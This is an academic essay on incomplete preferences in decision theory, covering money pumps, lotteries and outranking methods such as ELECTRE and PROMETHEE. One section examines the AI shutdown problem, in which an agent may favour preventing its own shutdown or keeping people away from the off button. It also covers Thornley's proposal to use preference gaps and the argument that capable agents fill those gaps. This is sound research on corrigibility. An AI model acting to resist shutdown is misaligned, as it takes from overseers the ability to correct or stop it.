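Trying to prevent drift by settling each unranked pair with a second criterion can make matters worse. Gustafsson imagines someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, the same kind of cycle that Tversky looked for in his gambles. She strictly prefers what she gets in each swap around the cycle, so a dealer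 can charge her for every one.

### Two ways to stop the slide

A simple remedy is to accept a swap only if the new option is better. By transitivity, the final option is then better than the first. But this rule can miss large gains. Suppose someone has a job that scores 0, at the bottom of a ladder of jobs that score 0.9, 1.8 and so on up to 9, each open only to people who have the job just below it. No single step exceeds the threshold, so she stays at the bottom. The rule also makes the outcome depend heavily on where people start. If neither law nor philosophy is the better career, people stay in whichever one they began in.

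The other remedy is for the agent to remember which options it has turned down. Elliott Thornley proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than one of those options. The employee whose first job scored 9 can move to one that scores 8.1, but she will never accept anything below 8, however many offers she gets. The traveller can exchange Australia with the bonus for South Africa, but must then refuse Australia without the bonus.

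The rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided she can always keep what she has. Her current option is not worse than anything she has turned down, because otherwise she would already have broken the rule. Suppose she is now offered something better, but the rule forbids it because it is worse than an option she gave up earlier. By transitivity, her current option would also be worse than that earlier option, which has just been ruled out. At every stage, she therefore has a maximal option among everything she could have taken so far, as if she had chosen once from a single menu.

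Thornley's own proof also covers cases in which the agent cannot keep what she has. It shows that if she knows all the coming offers and can work out what she would do at each later stage, she will never enter a branch where every outcome is worse than something she could have had.

Remembering past options prevents losses, but an agent must also consider future options to avoid missing gains. In a later reply to critics, Thornley extended the policy so that the agent does not settle for something worse than an option it could reach later. The table compares the rules for two travellers. The first begins with Australia plus $100, and a dealer offers South Africa and then plain Australia. The second begins with plain Australia and can get Australia plus $100 only by way of South Africa.

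| Rule | First traveller may end with | Second traveller may end with |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything that is not worse | Plain Australia | Australia plus $100 |
| Accept only improvements | Australia plus $100 | Plain Australia |
| Refuse anything worse than an earlier option | Australia plus $100 or South Africa | Any of the three |
| The same, with foresight | Australia plus $100 or South Africa | Australia plus $100 or South Africa |

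Gustafsson raises a difficulty for any rule about whole sequences of choices. When the first traveller decides whether to accept plain Australia, the trip with the bonus is no longer available, and she has no preference between the two remaining options. If taking plain Australia is not irrational at that moment, a rule that forbids only the pair of swaps cannot guide her at any point. Gustafsson therefore holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.

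Rabinowicz suggested a counterexample in which someone is undecided between two orderings. One ranks South Africa above both Australian trips, and the other ranks it below both. The first swap is an improvement according to the first ordering, and the second swap is an improvement according to the second, so neither swap seems irrational. But according to both orderings, making both swaps leaves her with a worse trip than she started with. Gustafsson answers that the example still does not explain how the irrationality of making both swaps could keep her from making them.

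One possible solution is for her to assume that her earlier choices were rational, which game theorists call forward induction. Giving up Australia with the bonus made sense only if she was going to keep South Africa. Taking plain Australia now would make the first swap a bad one, so her earlier choice would make the second swap itself irrational.

Gustafsson asks whether rationality requires the memory rule. Thornley does not need to settle this, because he wants to predict how very capable artificial agents will behave. Such an agent has a good reason to follow the rule either way, since the rule prevents losses and never conflicts with the agent's preferences.

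### A contract about pizza

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful AI system that does not interfere with people's ability to turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions of a theorem Thornley published in 2024. They include that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from later choices, and is indifferent to whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button except where this affects the results. Such an agent acts on its preferences about the results, so it will often favour preventing shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on.

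Thornley proposes giving the agent a gap in its preferences between outcomes that differ in when it shuts down, so that it will not give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. A tie would not be enough, because a slight improvement to either outcome would make the agent prefer it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead proposes layered utilities, in which no gain in a lower layer can make up for a loss in a higher one.

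The proposal works only if a capable agent will keep its gaps. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that it will not, though Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier. In their example, they share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John rates mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. As a pair, they therefore rank pepperoni above mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either, which is the single-improvement pattern.

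John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. But the two changes together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. So they can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

The terms depend on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that in 100 meals, they start with mushroom and can change to anchovy in 20, and start with anchovy and can change to pepperoni in the other 80.

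| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his a quarter of the time | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

The second agreement is bad for David, but the third is better for both, since it replaces all the mushroom pizzas with pepperoni and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell use random vetoes in this way to show that such a gain is always possible when preferences have the single improvement pattern. A strict partial order without that pattern is a complete ranking with ties, so they conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them.

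They also point out weaknesses in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they consider each offer but think about it when they sign the contract. This combination makes more sense if the planning comes from elsewhere, such as from a designer or a training process that rewards good results. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied that the losses come from the veto, the rule of accepting only improvements. An agent that knows it can later exchange anchovy for pepperoni will accept anchovy for that reason, without needing a contract. An agent that can't see the later offer won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents do look ahead but seldom know which offers will come. Thornley responded that they can still estimate the chance of each offer and compare whole plans.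 In the pizza example, an agent that did so would adopt the third row of the table on its own.

A far-sighted designer could still complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but Thornley gives a case where this would not help. The agent chooses between A and B. There is a 0.5 chance that choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and a 0.5 chance that choosing A would instead lead to an offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses an improved version of what it chose is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5, so making it always choose A or always choose B would not lower that chance. A designer who wants the agent to have gaps in its preferences can also leave them in.

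Thornley concedes that an agent's usual reason to protect its preferences does not extend to its preference gaps. The usual reason is that if its preferences changed, it would make choices that it now regards as worse. But if an agent with no preference between A and B came to prefer A, it would choose A, which it does not object to now. So even if nothing pushes the agent to fill its gaps, it may have no reason to keep them, which is a serious weakness in a safety measure.

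### Is it a complete ranking after all?

Petersen generalized the memory rule into one called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each stage, the agent considers the plans that are now acceptable and follows any that was not worse than another of them earlier. Petersen proves that, without uncertainty, an agent following this rule never ends up with something worse than it could have had, whether it makes a new plan at each stage or reasons backwards from the end. Under uncertainty, the proof for agents that keep making new plans assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

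Wentworth objected that such an agent just completes its preferences at the start. It picks one plan from several acceptable ones, then behaves as if it had a complete ranking with that plan at the top. This could be dangerous in the shutdown case if the plan it happened to pick included keeping people away from the button.

Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have set off for the water. If A, A+ and B are available, an agent with gaps in its preferences may choose B today and A+ tomorrow, which a strict preference for B over A+ would rule out. Petersen adds that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions on how the agent acts, but Petersen had not yet worked out formally how they combine with this rule.

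Both are right, but about different cases. If the agent knows every offer in advance and goes through the series once, some complete ranking always fits what it does, because it ends with a maximal option and some ordering places that option first. If later offers come as a surprise, there may be no such ranking. Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If an agent with a complete ranking made the first two trades without expecting more, it would have to rank A and B as equal, so it would accept B+. The memory rule allows the refusal because A is not worse than B+.

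Surprises can also narrow the agent's choices. Suppose it gives up A+ for B, believing that this is its last trade, and then unexpectedly has the chance to exchange B for A. It has no preference between A and B, but the rule makes it refuse. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves that it never rules out options that are unranked with each other if nothing the agent has met is better than any of them.

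Petersen's stronger result gives a minimum number of options that must stay open in this way. It sorts options into classes so that two options are comparable if and only if they are in the same class. The agent always remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes.

This result does not apply to most of the cases that motivate gaps. A legal career at $200,000 is comparable with one at $80,000, and it may also be clearly better than the philosophical career. If it is, the sorting puts all three in one class, even though the legal career at $80,000 and the philosophical career are unranked against each other. The stronger guarantee therefore holds only if no salary could make law the better career.

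## Lotteries over two trips: what happens when probability is added

A traveller who cannot rank a trip to Australia against a trip to South Africa may still have to choose between chances of getting them. In decision theory, a lottery is a list of prizes with a probability for each. The usual measure of its value is its expected score, the sum of each prize's score multiplied by its probability.

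Most theories of choice under risk include the independence axiom, which requires that one lottery be better than another exactly when it remains better after we mix both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Suppose a trip to Australia with a $100 bonus is better than the same trip without it, and a coin toss decides whether the traveller goes to Australia or spends a weekend at a nearby lake. The lake weekend is the same whether or not the Australian trip includes the bonus, so by independence the gamble that includes the bonus is better.

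### A lead that shrinks

A fixed threshold breaks this axiom. Suppose the threshold is 1 and one trip scores 1.5 more than another, so it is better. Now consider two gambles, each giving one of the trips on heads and the lake weekend on tails. Their expected scores differ by half of 1.5, or 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the gambles are unranked. Even if one trip scored 100 more than the other, the gambles would be unranked if each gave only a 1 per cent chance of its trip.

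Nobody has to detect anything subtle to see that a 1 per cent chance of a better trip beats a 1 per cent chance of a worse one, if everything else is the same. A defender of thresholds therefore gains little by answering that people do overlook small differences in probability.

Intervals have a similar problem. In *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) study lotteries whose values are intervals instead of single numbers. A natural rule is to average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. In the earlier example, Australia had the interval [10, 15], Australia with $1,000 had [110, 115] and South Africa had [10, 112]. A half-and-half gamble between Australia and South Africa then gets [10, 63.5], and the same gamble with $1,000 added to the Australian trip gets [60, 113.5]. These intervals overlap, so the gamble with the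 $1,000 no longer counts as better. South Africa's imprecise value widens both intervals, although South Africa is the same prize in both gambles.

### From one improvement to a complete ranking

The conflict with independence does not depend on particular scores. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is unranked relative to both. Consider four lotteries over these options.

| Lottery | Chance of A+ | Chance of A | Chance of B |
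|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| R | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| S | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Independence settles four comparisons:

- P is better than Q, because they differ only in that P has A+ where Q has A, with a probability of 25 per cent.
- R is better than S for the same reason.
- P is not better than S. They share a 25 per cent chance of A+ and a 25 per cent chance of A. In the remaining half, P has A+ and S has B, and A+ is not better than B.
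- R is not better than Q. They share a 50 per cent chance of A+, and in the other half R has B and Q has A.

This is the two-way improvement pattern, which no interval order can represent. So an interval order that satisfies independence for all lotteries cannot contain even a single improvement pattern. A strict partial order without that pattern is a complete ranking. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, credits the corresponding 1968 result for semiorders to Peter Fishburn.

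The argument uses independence in both directions, so mixing neither removes nor creates a betterness relation. It does not use continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in probability do not cause sudden reversals. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) sets out that a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and any of three continuity conditions ranks lotteries by the expected score of a single utility function. Adding continuity therefore reduces the interval order to standard expected utility theory.

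### What it costs to keep thresholds

Thresholds for lotteries therefore require a weaker independence axiom. Fishburn, and later Yutaka Nakamura, considered one under which, if p is better than q and p′ is better than q′, a mixture of p and p′ is better than the same mixture of q and q′. A fixed threshold satisfies this axiom, since two leads above the threshold, such as 1.5 and 1.2, average to a lead that is also above it. The axiom does not apply when the two mixtures share a prize, because no prize is better than itself. In *Expected utility with an interval ordered structure* (1988), Nakamura showed that an interval order with two independence axioms and a strong continuity condition has an expected utility function with a threshold. The threshold can vary between lotteries, but it is linear in the probabilities, like the expected score.

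Philippe Vincke kept independence but applied it to the "transitive core", the ranking recovered from comparisons with third options. With a fixed threshold, the core is the complete ranking by expected score, where a lead of 0.75 still counts. *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* (Dalkiran, Dokumaci and Kara, 2018) takes the same approach and solves a problem Fishburn had left open by giving axioms for expected utility with a constant threshold. Koida objects that choices readily reveal the preferences themselves but not the core. Such a ranking also makes more sense for cups of coffee than for two careers.

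Koida's own model lets the threshold depend on the kind of difference between two lotteries. Someone may readily prefer $101 to $100 but be unable to rank either against an even chance of $50 or $200. The threshold can be zero for the extra dollar, which is purely an improvement, and infinite for exchanging a sure sum for the gamble. This avoids the main defect of a semiorder, which applies the same threshold to both comparisons.

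Koida also proves that if such preferences satisfy full independence, zero and infinity are the only possible thresholds. If a threshold were finite and above zero, then for some kind of difference, a large lead would count and a small one would not. But mixing both lotteries with a common prize can shrink the large lead to the size of the small one, and by independence the shrunken lead would still have to count.

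Even if the threshold is infinite, a large bonus may make Australia better than South Africa, because it changes the kind of difference between the trips, and the threshold for the new kind may be zero. Koida associates finite thresholds with limited discrimination and infinite ones with uncertainty about tastes. On this account, Luce's coffee drinker has limited discrimination, while the undecided traveller is uncertain about tastes, and only the traveller's uncertainty is compatible with full independence.

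### Utility functions without completeness

If we give up completeness, we can keep independence in full. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, satisfies independence and is continuous. Continuity here means that if each lottery in one series is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both series approach a limit, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. They prove that these assumptions guarantee a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The theorem requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list does.

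Such a set always satisfies independence, because under each function a common prize adds the same amount to both gambles. Of the three travellers from the discussion of intervals, one scores Australia 30 and South Africa 10, one scores both 20, and one scores Australia 10 and South Africa 30. A $100 bonus adds 1 to the score of any trip. A half-and-half gamble between Australia with the bonus and South Africa therefore scores 0.5 higher for all three travellers than the same gamble without the bonus, so it is better.

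The theorem uses a slightly weaker standard of "better" than the unanimity rule. A lottery that is ahead under some functions and tied under the rest counts as better.

Lotteries also reveal more about the set than sure options do. Suppose the keen travellers had milder tastes and scored their favourite trip 25 and the other 15. The four options (each trip with and without the bonus) would still compare in the same way. Now compare Australia for certain with a ticket that gives a 94 per cent chance of Australia plus $100 and a 6 per cent chance of South Africa with no bonus. For the mild enthusiast for Australia, the ticket is worth 25.34, slightly more than 25. For the original enthusiast, it is worth 29.74, slightly less than 30. The ticket is therefore better than plain Australia if tastes are mild, but the two are unranked if tastes are strong.

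Dubra and colleagues prove that the set of functions is unique apart from three changes that do not affect which lotteries are better: rescaling a function, adding a constant to it, and including averages of functions already in the set. The indifferent traveller's scores are the average of the other two travellers' scores, so the set can include or omit them. Comparisons between lotteries therefore do not settle whether indifference between Australia and South Africa is reasonable.

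The result can fail when there are very many prizes, though not for lotteries over a few trips. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that mixture continuity is necessary for a set of utility functions to represent a preference relation, but is sufficient only if the space of lotteries has countable dimension. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows that for some sets of prizes, a relation can satisfy independence and a form of sequential continuity without any set of functions representing it.

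### Schmeidler's theorem

The continuity condition has to be chosen with care. *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (Schmeidler, 1971) proved that two natural conditions together force completeness. *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) gives the exact statement, which assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, that at least one option is better than another, and that the options form a connected space, as lotteries do because their probabilities vary smoothly. The two conditions are as follows.

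- Closed: if a series of options that are all at least as good as x approaches a limit, the limit is also at least as good as x. The same holds for options that x is at least as good as.
- Open: if y is better than x, everything close enough to y is also better than x. The same holds for options worse than x.

Giarlotta and Watson add that Juan Dubra later proved a version for lotteries over a finite list of prizes. Given independence, a short argument shows why the single improvement pattern cannot occur when both conditions hold.

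1. Start with Australia plus $100, and gradually raise the chance of getting South Africa instead. At first the lottery is better than plain Australia. By the end it is South Africa for certain, which is not better.
2. Take the point where the lottery first stops being better. By the open condition, it is not better at that point, since otherwise it would still be better slightly further on.
3. By the closed condition, the lottery at that point is at least as good as plain Australia, because everything just before it was. The two are therefore equally good.
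4. Australia plus $100 is better than plain Australia, so it is better than this lottery too. But the lottery is just Australia plus $100 with some chance of South Africa mixed in. By independence, Australia plus $100 is better than South Africa, which contradicts the pattern.

Of the three travellers, the one keen on Australia stops favouring the lottery when the chance of South Africa reaches 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. At exactly 1 in 21 she is indifferent between the lottery and plain Australia, while the other two still favour the lottery, so it is still better on the definition that Dubra and colleagues use. With any higher chance of South Africa, the lottery and plain Australia are unranked, so the open condition fails.

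A defender of unranked options should reject the open condition. Together, the open and closed conditions allow a lottery to stop being better only by first becoming equally good, and anyone who believes that some options are unranked already denies this. Rejecting the closed condition would also block the argument, but the theorem of Dubra and colleagues needs a condition of that kind.

Another possibility is to redefine "better". Rabinowicz allows an option to be at least as good as another without being better or equally good. The lottery could have this status at exactly 1 in 21. Both conditions then hold for the three travellers without completeness, because "better" no longer means "at least as good, but not the other way round". Giarlotta and Watson cite Edi Karni's result that, under some such non-standard definitions, incompleteness is compatible with all the continuity conditions.

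The choice of continuity condition doesn't matter for a complete ranking that satisfies independence, because the usual conditions are interchangeable there. It is therefore easy to carry over a seemingly harmless condition from the standard theory and accidentally rule out gaps.

### Hare's coin toss

Caspar Hare's 2010 paper "Take the Sugar" raised a problem that occurs even if everyone agrees about the prizes. In Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume, Rabinowicz presents it using two holiday trips and a fair coin. The table gives the two lotteries he compares, adapted to Australia and South Africa, and two more useful in the argument.

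| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Australia | South Africa |
| Swapped with bonuses | South Africa with $100 | Australia with $100 |
| Swapped without bonuses | South Africa | Australia |
| Plain with bonuses | Australia with $100 | South Africa with $100 |

It seems that the swapped lottery with bonuses is not better than the plain one. If the coin lands heads, it gives the traveller South Africa with $100 instead of Australia, which is not better. If the coin lands tails, it gives her Australia with $100 instead of South Africa, which is not better either. She therefore knows in advance that, however the coin lands, she will not get a better trip than the plain lottery would have given her. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody and others accept this reasoning.

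All the utility functions rank the two lotteries the opposite way. For each of the three travellers, the plain lottery has an expected score of 20, and the swapped lottery with bonuses has 21. Hare and Rabinowicz also think the swapped lottery is better.

Rabinowicz's main argument uses neither utility functions nor independence, an axiom he considers highly problematic because of the counterexamples that began with Maurice Allais. The swapped lottery without bonuses gives the same trips with the same chances as the plain lottery. The two are equally good, since heads and tails are equally likely and have no value in themselves. The swapped lottery with bonuses is better than the one without them however the coin lands. By PI-transitivity, the swapped lottery with bonuses is also better than the plain lottery.

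One objection is that the two lotteries without bonuses may not be equally good. If the traveller takes the swapped lottery without bonuses and goes to South Africa, she can regret missing the same trip with $100. If she takes the plain lottery, no available trip would have been better in either case. Rabinowicz answers by adding the plain lottery with bonuses to the menu, so that both lotteries without bonuses leave the same room for regret. This answer is only partial, because someone who thinks value depends on the alternatives can still say the original pair is unranked when nothing else is available. But it refutes the general principle that a lottery is never better unless it has a better prize on heads or on tails.

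That principle also resembles one that is clearly false. A $1 bet on heads and a $1 bet on tails are equally good before the toss, although their results are unequal however the coin lands. So a relation that holds between the results in every case need not hold between the lotteries.

Another objection is that the argument works only for a perfectly fair coin. If heads is slightly more likely than tails, the two lotteries without bonuses no longer give the same chances. Rabinowicz replies that the lotteries should be unranked when the bias is large, and that expected utility still gives the right answer when it is small. For the three travellers, the swapped lottery with bonuses is better as long as the chance of heads is between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. At 55 per cent, the traveller keen on Australia would prefer the plain lottery.

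We don't need exact scores if the coin is fair. The traveller keen on Australia ranks the prizes, from best to worst, as Australia with $100, Australia alone, South Africa with $100, and South Africa alone. The swap with bonuses moves her from the bottom of this list to the top on tails, and from second place to third on heads. The gain is therefore larger than the loss, whatever numbers we assign in that order. The same reasoning works for any complete ordering in which the bonuses are improvements.

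The argument does not cover cases where a reasonable person may have no preference at all between the trips, because gains and losses are then undefined. Rabinowicz replies that if the person may fill in the missing preferences in various ways, her attitude should reflect what those ways have in common, and they all favour the swapped lottery with bonuses. This seems right for holidays, but it does not help when it would be unreasonable either to rank the options or to be indifferent between them, as with a parent's choice between two children.

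Manzini and Mariotti use an axiom on which, if p is unranked with q and p′ with q′, a mixture of p and p′ is unranked with the same mixture of q and q′. Averaged intervals satisfy this axiom, which would leave Hare's two lotteries unranked, as the other side of the dispute holds. But an interval order cannot contain the four trips, because they form the two-way improvement pattern. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, notes that once such a pattern exists, the axiom conflicts with stochastic dominance. This widely accepted principle favours one lottery over another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

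### When no prize is better than any other

Hare's case is consistent with a weaker principle, Negative Dominance. It requires that if one lottery is better than another, at least one of its possible prizes is better than at least one of the other's, even if the two prizes come from different coin outcomes. The swapped lottery with bonuses meets this requirement because Australia with $100 is better than Australia. Lederman points out that every plausible theory satisfies Negative Dominance when preferences are complete.

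Lederman then shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if preferences have gaps on a rich enough set of options. Suppose a consumer likes both apples and oranges but cannot rank her present holdings against gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or against the reverse trade. A coin toss between the two trades gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange, which would certainly be an improvement. If apples may have any weight from 30 to 70 per cent and oranges the rest, neither trade is ranked against keeping what she has, but the coin toss has an expected gain of 1 at every weight, so the unanimity rule makes it better. Negative Dominance implies that the coin toss is not better, because she will end up with one of the trades, and neither is better than what she has.

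Lederman therefore explores giving up independence, and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance, stochastic dominance and a weakened form of independence is consistent.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related case to argue against gaps themselves. Their example concerns the lives of two people, but trips for two friends have the same structure. In the first lottery, a coin decides which friend goes to Australia and which to South Africa. In the second, both friends go to Australia with $100 each if the coin lands heads, and both go to South Africa if it lands tails. Each friend has an even chance of either destination in both lotteries, but the second adds a bonus to Australia, so it seems better for both friends and therefore better overall. However, sending one friend to each place is unranked with either sending both to Australia with the bonus or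 sending both to South Africa. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is therefore not better.

Under each traveller's utility function, the two friends' scores for one trip to each place total 40. Two trips to Australia with $100 total 62, 42 or 22, depending on the function, and two to South Africa total 20, 40 or 60 respectively. The average of the Australian and South African totals is 41 under every function, so the lottery with the bonus is better by the unanimity rule.

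Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for defenders of gaps is to reject Negative Dominance, especially if they regard gaps as indeterminacy between complete rankings. I think this is right for the indeterminacy view, because the coin toss's possible gain outweighs its possible loss under every ranking. Rejecting Negative Dominance is harder for someone who thinks the options are unranked because they have no common measure, since it is then unclear what makes the gain larger than the loss. Schoenfield and Doody cannot reject it without giving up their view of Hare's case, because the principle they accept there implies Negative Dominance.

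### Averaging over the weights

The expected scores above are averages over the coin's outcomes, calculated separately for each utility function. One could also average over the functions. For example, the department that gives research a weight between 40 and 60 per cent might treat all weights in that range as equally likely. Because the candidates' totals are linear in the weight, the average total is the total at the mean weight of 0.5. A+ then scores 6.25 and B scores 6, so A+ is better than B. Every other pair of candidates is also ranked or tied, because averaging replaces the set of functions with a single function and so removes the gaps in the ranking.

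The resulting ranking, like the degrees of betterness computed from weights, depends on whether the department spreads the probabilities evenly over percentages or over ratios of research to teaching. Spreading them over ratios gives research a mean weight of about 51.3 per cent. A then scores 6.05 and B 5.95, so the tie between the original candidates also disappears.

Averaging also needs a common scale for the different functions, which the betterness relation does not provide. Multiplying all the scores of the traveller keen on Australia by ten changes nothing under the unanimity rule. But if we average her new scores with the original scores of the traveller keen on South Africa, Australia's average rises from 20 to 155, while South Africa's rises only to 65.

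If the department believes that one weight is correct but does not know which, averaging can be a reasonable way to choose. In that case, calling the candidates unranked would have been wrong, because either one was better or they were tied. If no weight is uniquely correct, the probabilities do not describe anything the department is uncertain about. A fair coin's chance of landing heads, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's views about research and teaching.

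Caution can also produce a complete ranking. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* starts from an incomplete preference with a set of utility functions, and values each lottery at the lowest sure amount that any function in the set treats as equivalent. In a simpler version for the department, each candidate is valued at her lowest total, so A and B tie at 5.6, and A+ and B+ tie at 5.8. A coin toss between A and B has an expected total of 6 at every weight. The cautious department would therefore rather toss a coin between A and B than hire either outright, although it ranks them as equals. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each one.

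## Ranking software and AI reward models that use thresholds or degrees

Some of the software that companies and public bodies use to compare options works with thresholds and degrees. Bernard Roy and others in France began developing the ELECTRE methods in the late 1960s, after they had trouble in practice giving every option a single score. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* lists uses including managing nuclear waste in Belgium, choosing a highway route in France and promoting navy officers in Portugal.

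### ELECTRE III: three thresholds

ELECTRE III compares options two at a time. It calculates the degree, from 0 to 1, to which one option "outranks" another, meaning that it is at least as good. Every criterion has a weight and three thresholds, which apply to the amount by which the first option trails the second on that criterion:

- Up to the indifference threshold, the deficit does not matter and the criterion gives the first option its full weight.
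- Between the indifference and preference thresholds, this support falls steadily to zero.
- Beyond the veto threshold, the deficit on this one criterion prevents the first option from outranking the second, however well it does on the others.

The total support is called the concordance, c. Each criterion also has a discordance, d, which rises from 0 to 1 as the deficit grows from the preference threshold to the veto threshold. ELECTRE III starts with c as the degree of outranking and multiplies it by (1 − d)/(1 − c) for each criterion whose d exceeds c.

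Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *ELECTRE Methods*, use an example to show what the thresholds are for. One option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4 on four equally weighted criteria, and a second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 against 8.1. If the second option's 7.3 rises to 7.5, its average becomes 8.15 and the order reverses. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, the concordances stay the same after this change, at 0.75 for the first option and 0.9 for the second. (The paper mistakenly adds up the 0.9 as 0.8.) With a veto threshold of 3, the first option cannot outrank the second, because it trails by 3.1 on the last criterion.

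A hypothetical example shows how the method handles small improvements. Job candidate A scores 8 for research and 4 for teaching, while B scores 4 for research and 8 for teaching. A+ is A with a research score of 8.5, and B+ is B with a teaching score of 8.5. Both criteria have equal weight, an indifference threshold of 0.25, a preference threshold of 1 and a veto threshold of 6.

| Comparison | Degree of outranking |
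|---|---|
| A+ outranks A | 1 |
| A outranks A+ | 0.83 |
| A+ outranks B | 0.4 |
| B outranks A+ | 0.3 |
| A outranks B, and B outranks A | 0.4 each |
| A+ outranks B+, and B+ outranks A+ | 0.3 each |

The comparisons for B+ with A and B mirror those for A+. If we count only degrees above 0.9, A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, and every other pair is unranked. ELECTRE can represent this two-way improvement pattern because its veto and separate criteria distinguish a conflict between research and teaching from a small lead in research. The result still depends on the indifference threshold. If that threshold were 0.5 or more, A would outrank A+ to degree 1, and A+ would no longer count as better than A, as in a semiorder with too high a threshold.

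An outranking relation may be incomplete and may contain cycles, so, as Bouyssou points out, further techniques are needed to get a recommendation from it. ELECTRE III builds one ranking from the top down and another from the bottom up, and keeps the comparisons on which they agree. For the four candidates, the top-down ranking starts with A+ and B+, because each is clearly better than one other candidate and no candidate is clearly better than either of them. The bottom-up ranking puts A and B last, because each is clearly worse than one other candidate and clearly better than none. Both rankings therefore place A+ above B, although the outranking relation did not rank that pair.

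### PROMETHEE: from degrees to flows

PROMETHEE, a family of methods that Jean-Pierre Brans and Bertrand Mareschal developed in the 1980s, explicitly uses degrees of preference. The user chooses a preference function for each criterion, which converts one option's advantage over another on that criterion into a number from 0 to 1. The weighted sum of these numbers is the degree to which the first option is preferred to the second. An option's positive flow is the average degree to which it is preferred to each of the others, and its negative flow is the average degree to which they are preferred to it.

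PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, the positive flow minus the negative flow, so it always gives a complete ranking. PROMETHEE I can leave some options unranked, because it places one option above another only if at least one flow favours it and neither flow favours the other. Two options tie if they have the same positive flow and the same negative flow.

Suppose research and teaching have equal weight, and preference rises in a straight line from 0 for no lead to 1 for a lead of 4 points or more.

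| Degree to which the row is preferred to the column | A | A+ | B | B+ | Positive flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| A+ | 0.0625 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.333 |
| B+ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | – | 0.354 |
| Negative flow | 0.354 | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.333 | |

A+ leads B by 4.5 points in research and trails by 4 in teaching. Both differences count as full preferences, so the direct comparison is even, at 0.5 each way. But A+ also beats A slightly, and B loses to B+ by the same amount. A+ therefore ranks above B, with a net flow of 0.021 against −0.021. PROMETHEE I gives the same ranking, because A+ has both the higher positive flow and the lower negative flow.

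The comparison changes with the menu, although the two candidates do not.

| Menu | A+ and B in PROMETHEE II | A+ and B in PROMETHEE I |
|---|---|---|
| A+, B | Tied | Tied |
| A+, A, B | A+ above B | Unranked |
| A+, A, B, B+ | A+ above B | A+ above B |

On the full menu this does little harm, since the department can hire B+ and has no reason to hire B. On the menu of three, nobody is better than B, yet PROMETHEE II ranks A+ first only because a slightly weaker version of A+ also applied. The method infers a ranking from comparisons with third options, much as Scott and Suppes did for semiorders, but it has no single scale to justify this.

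The shape of the preference function also matters. Mareschal (2015), in *Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation*, shows that PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as a weighted total if preference rises in a straight line on every criterion and reaches 1 at the same difference, provided no gap between the options is larger than that difference. It gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method based on average places, if any lead at all counts as a full preference. Both rankings put A+ and B+ above A and B.

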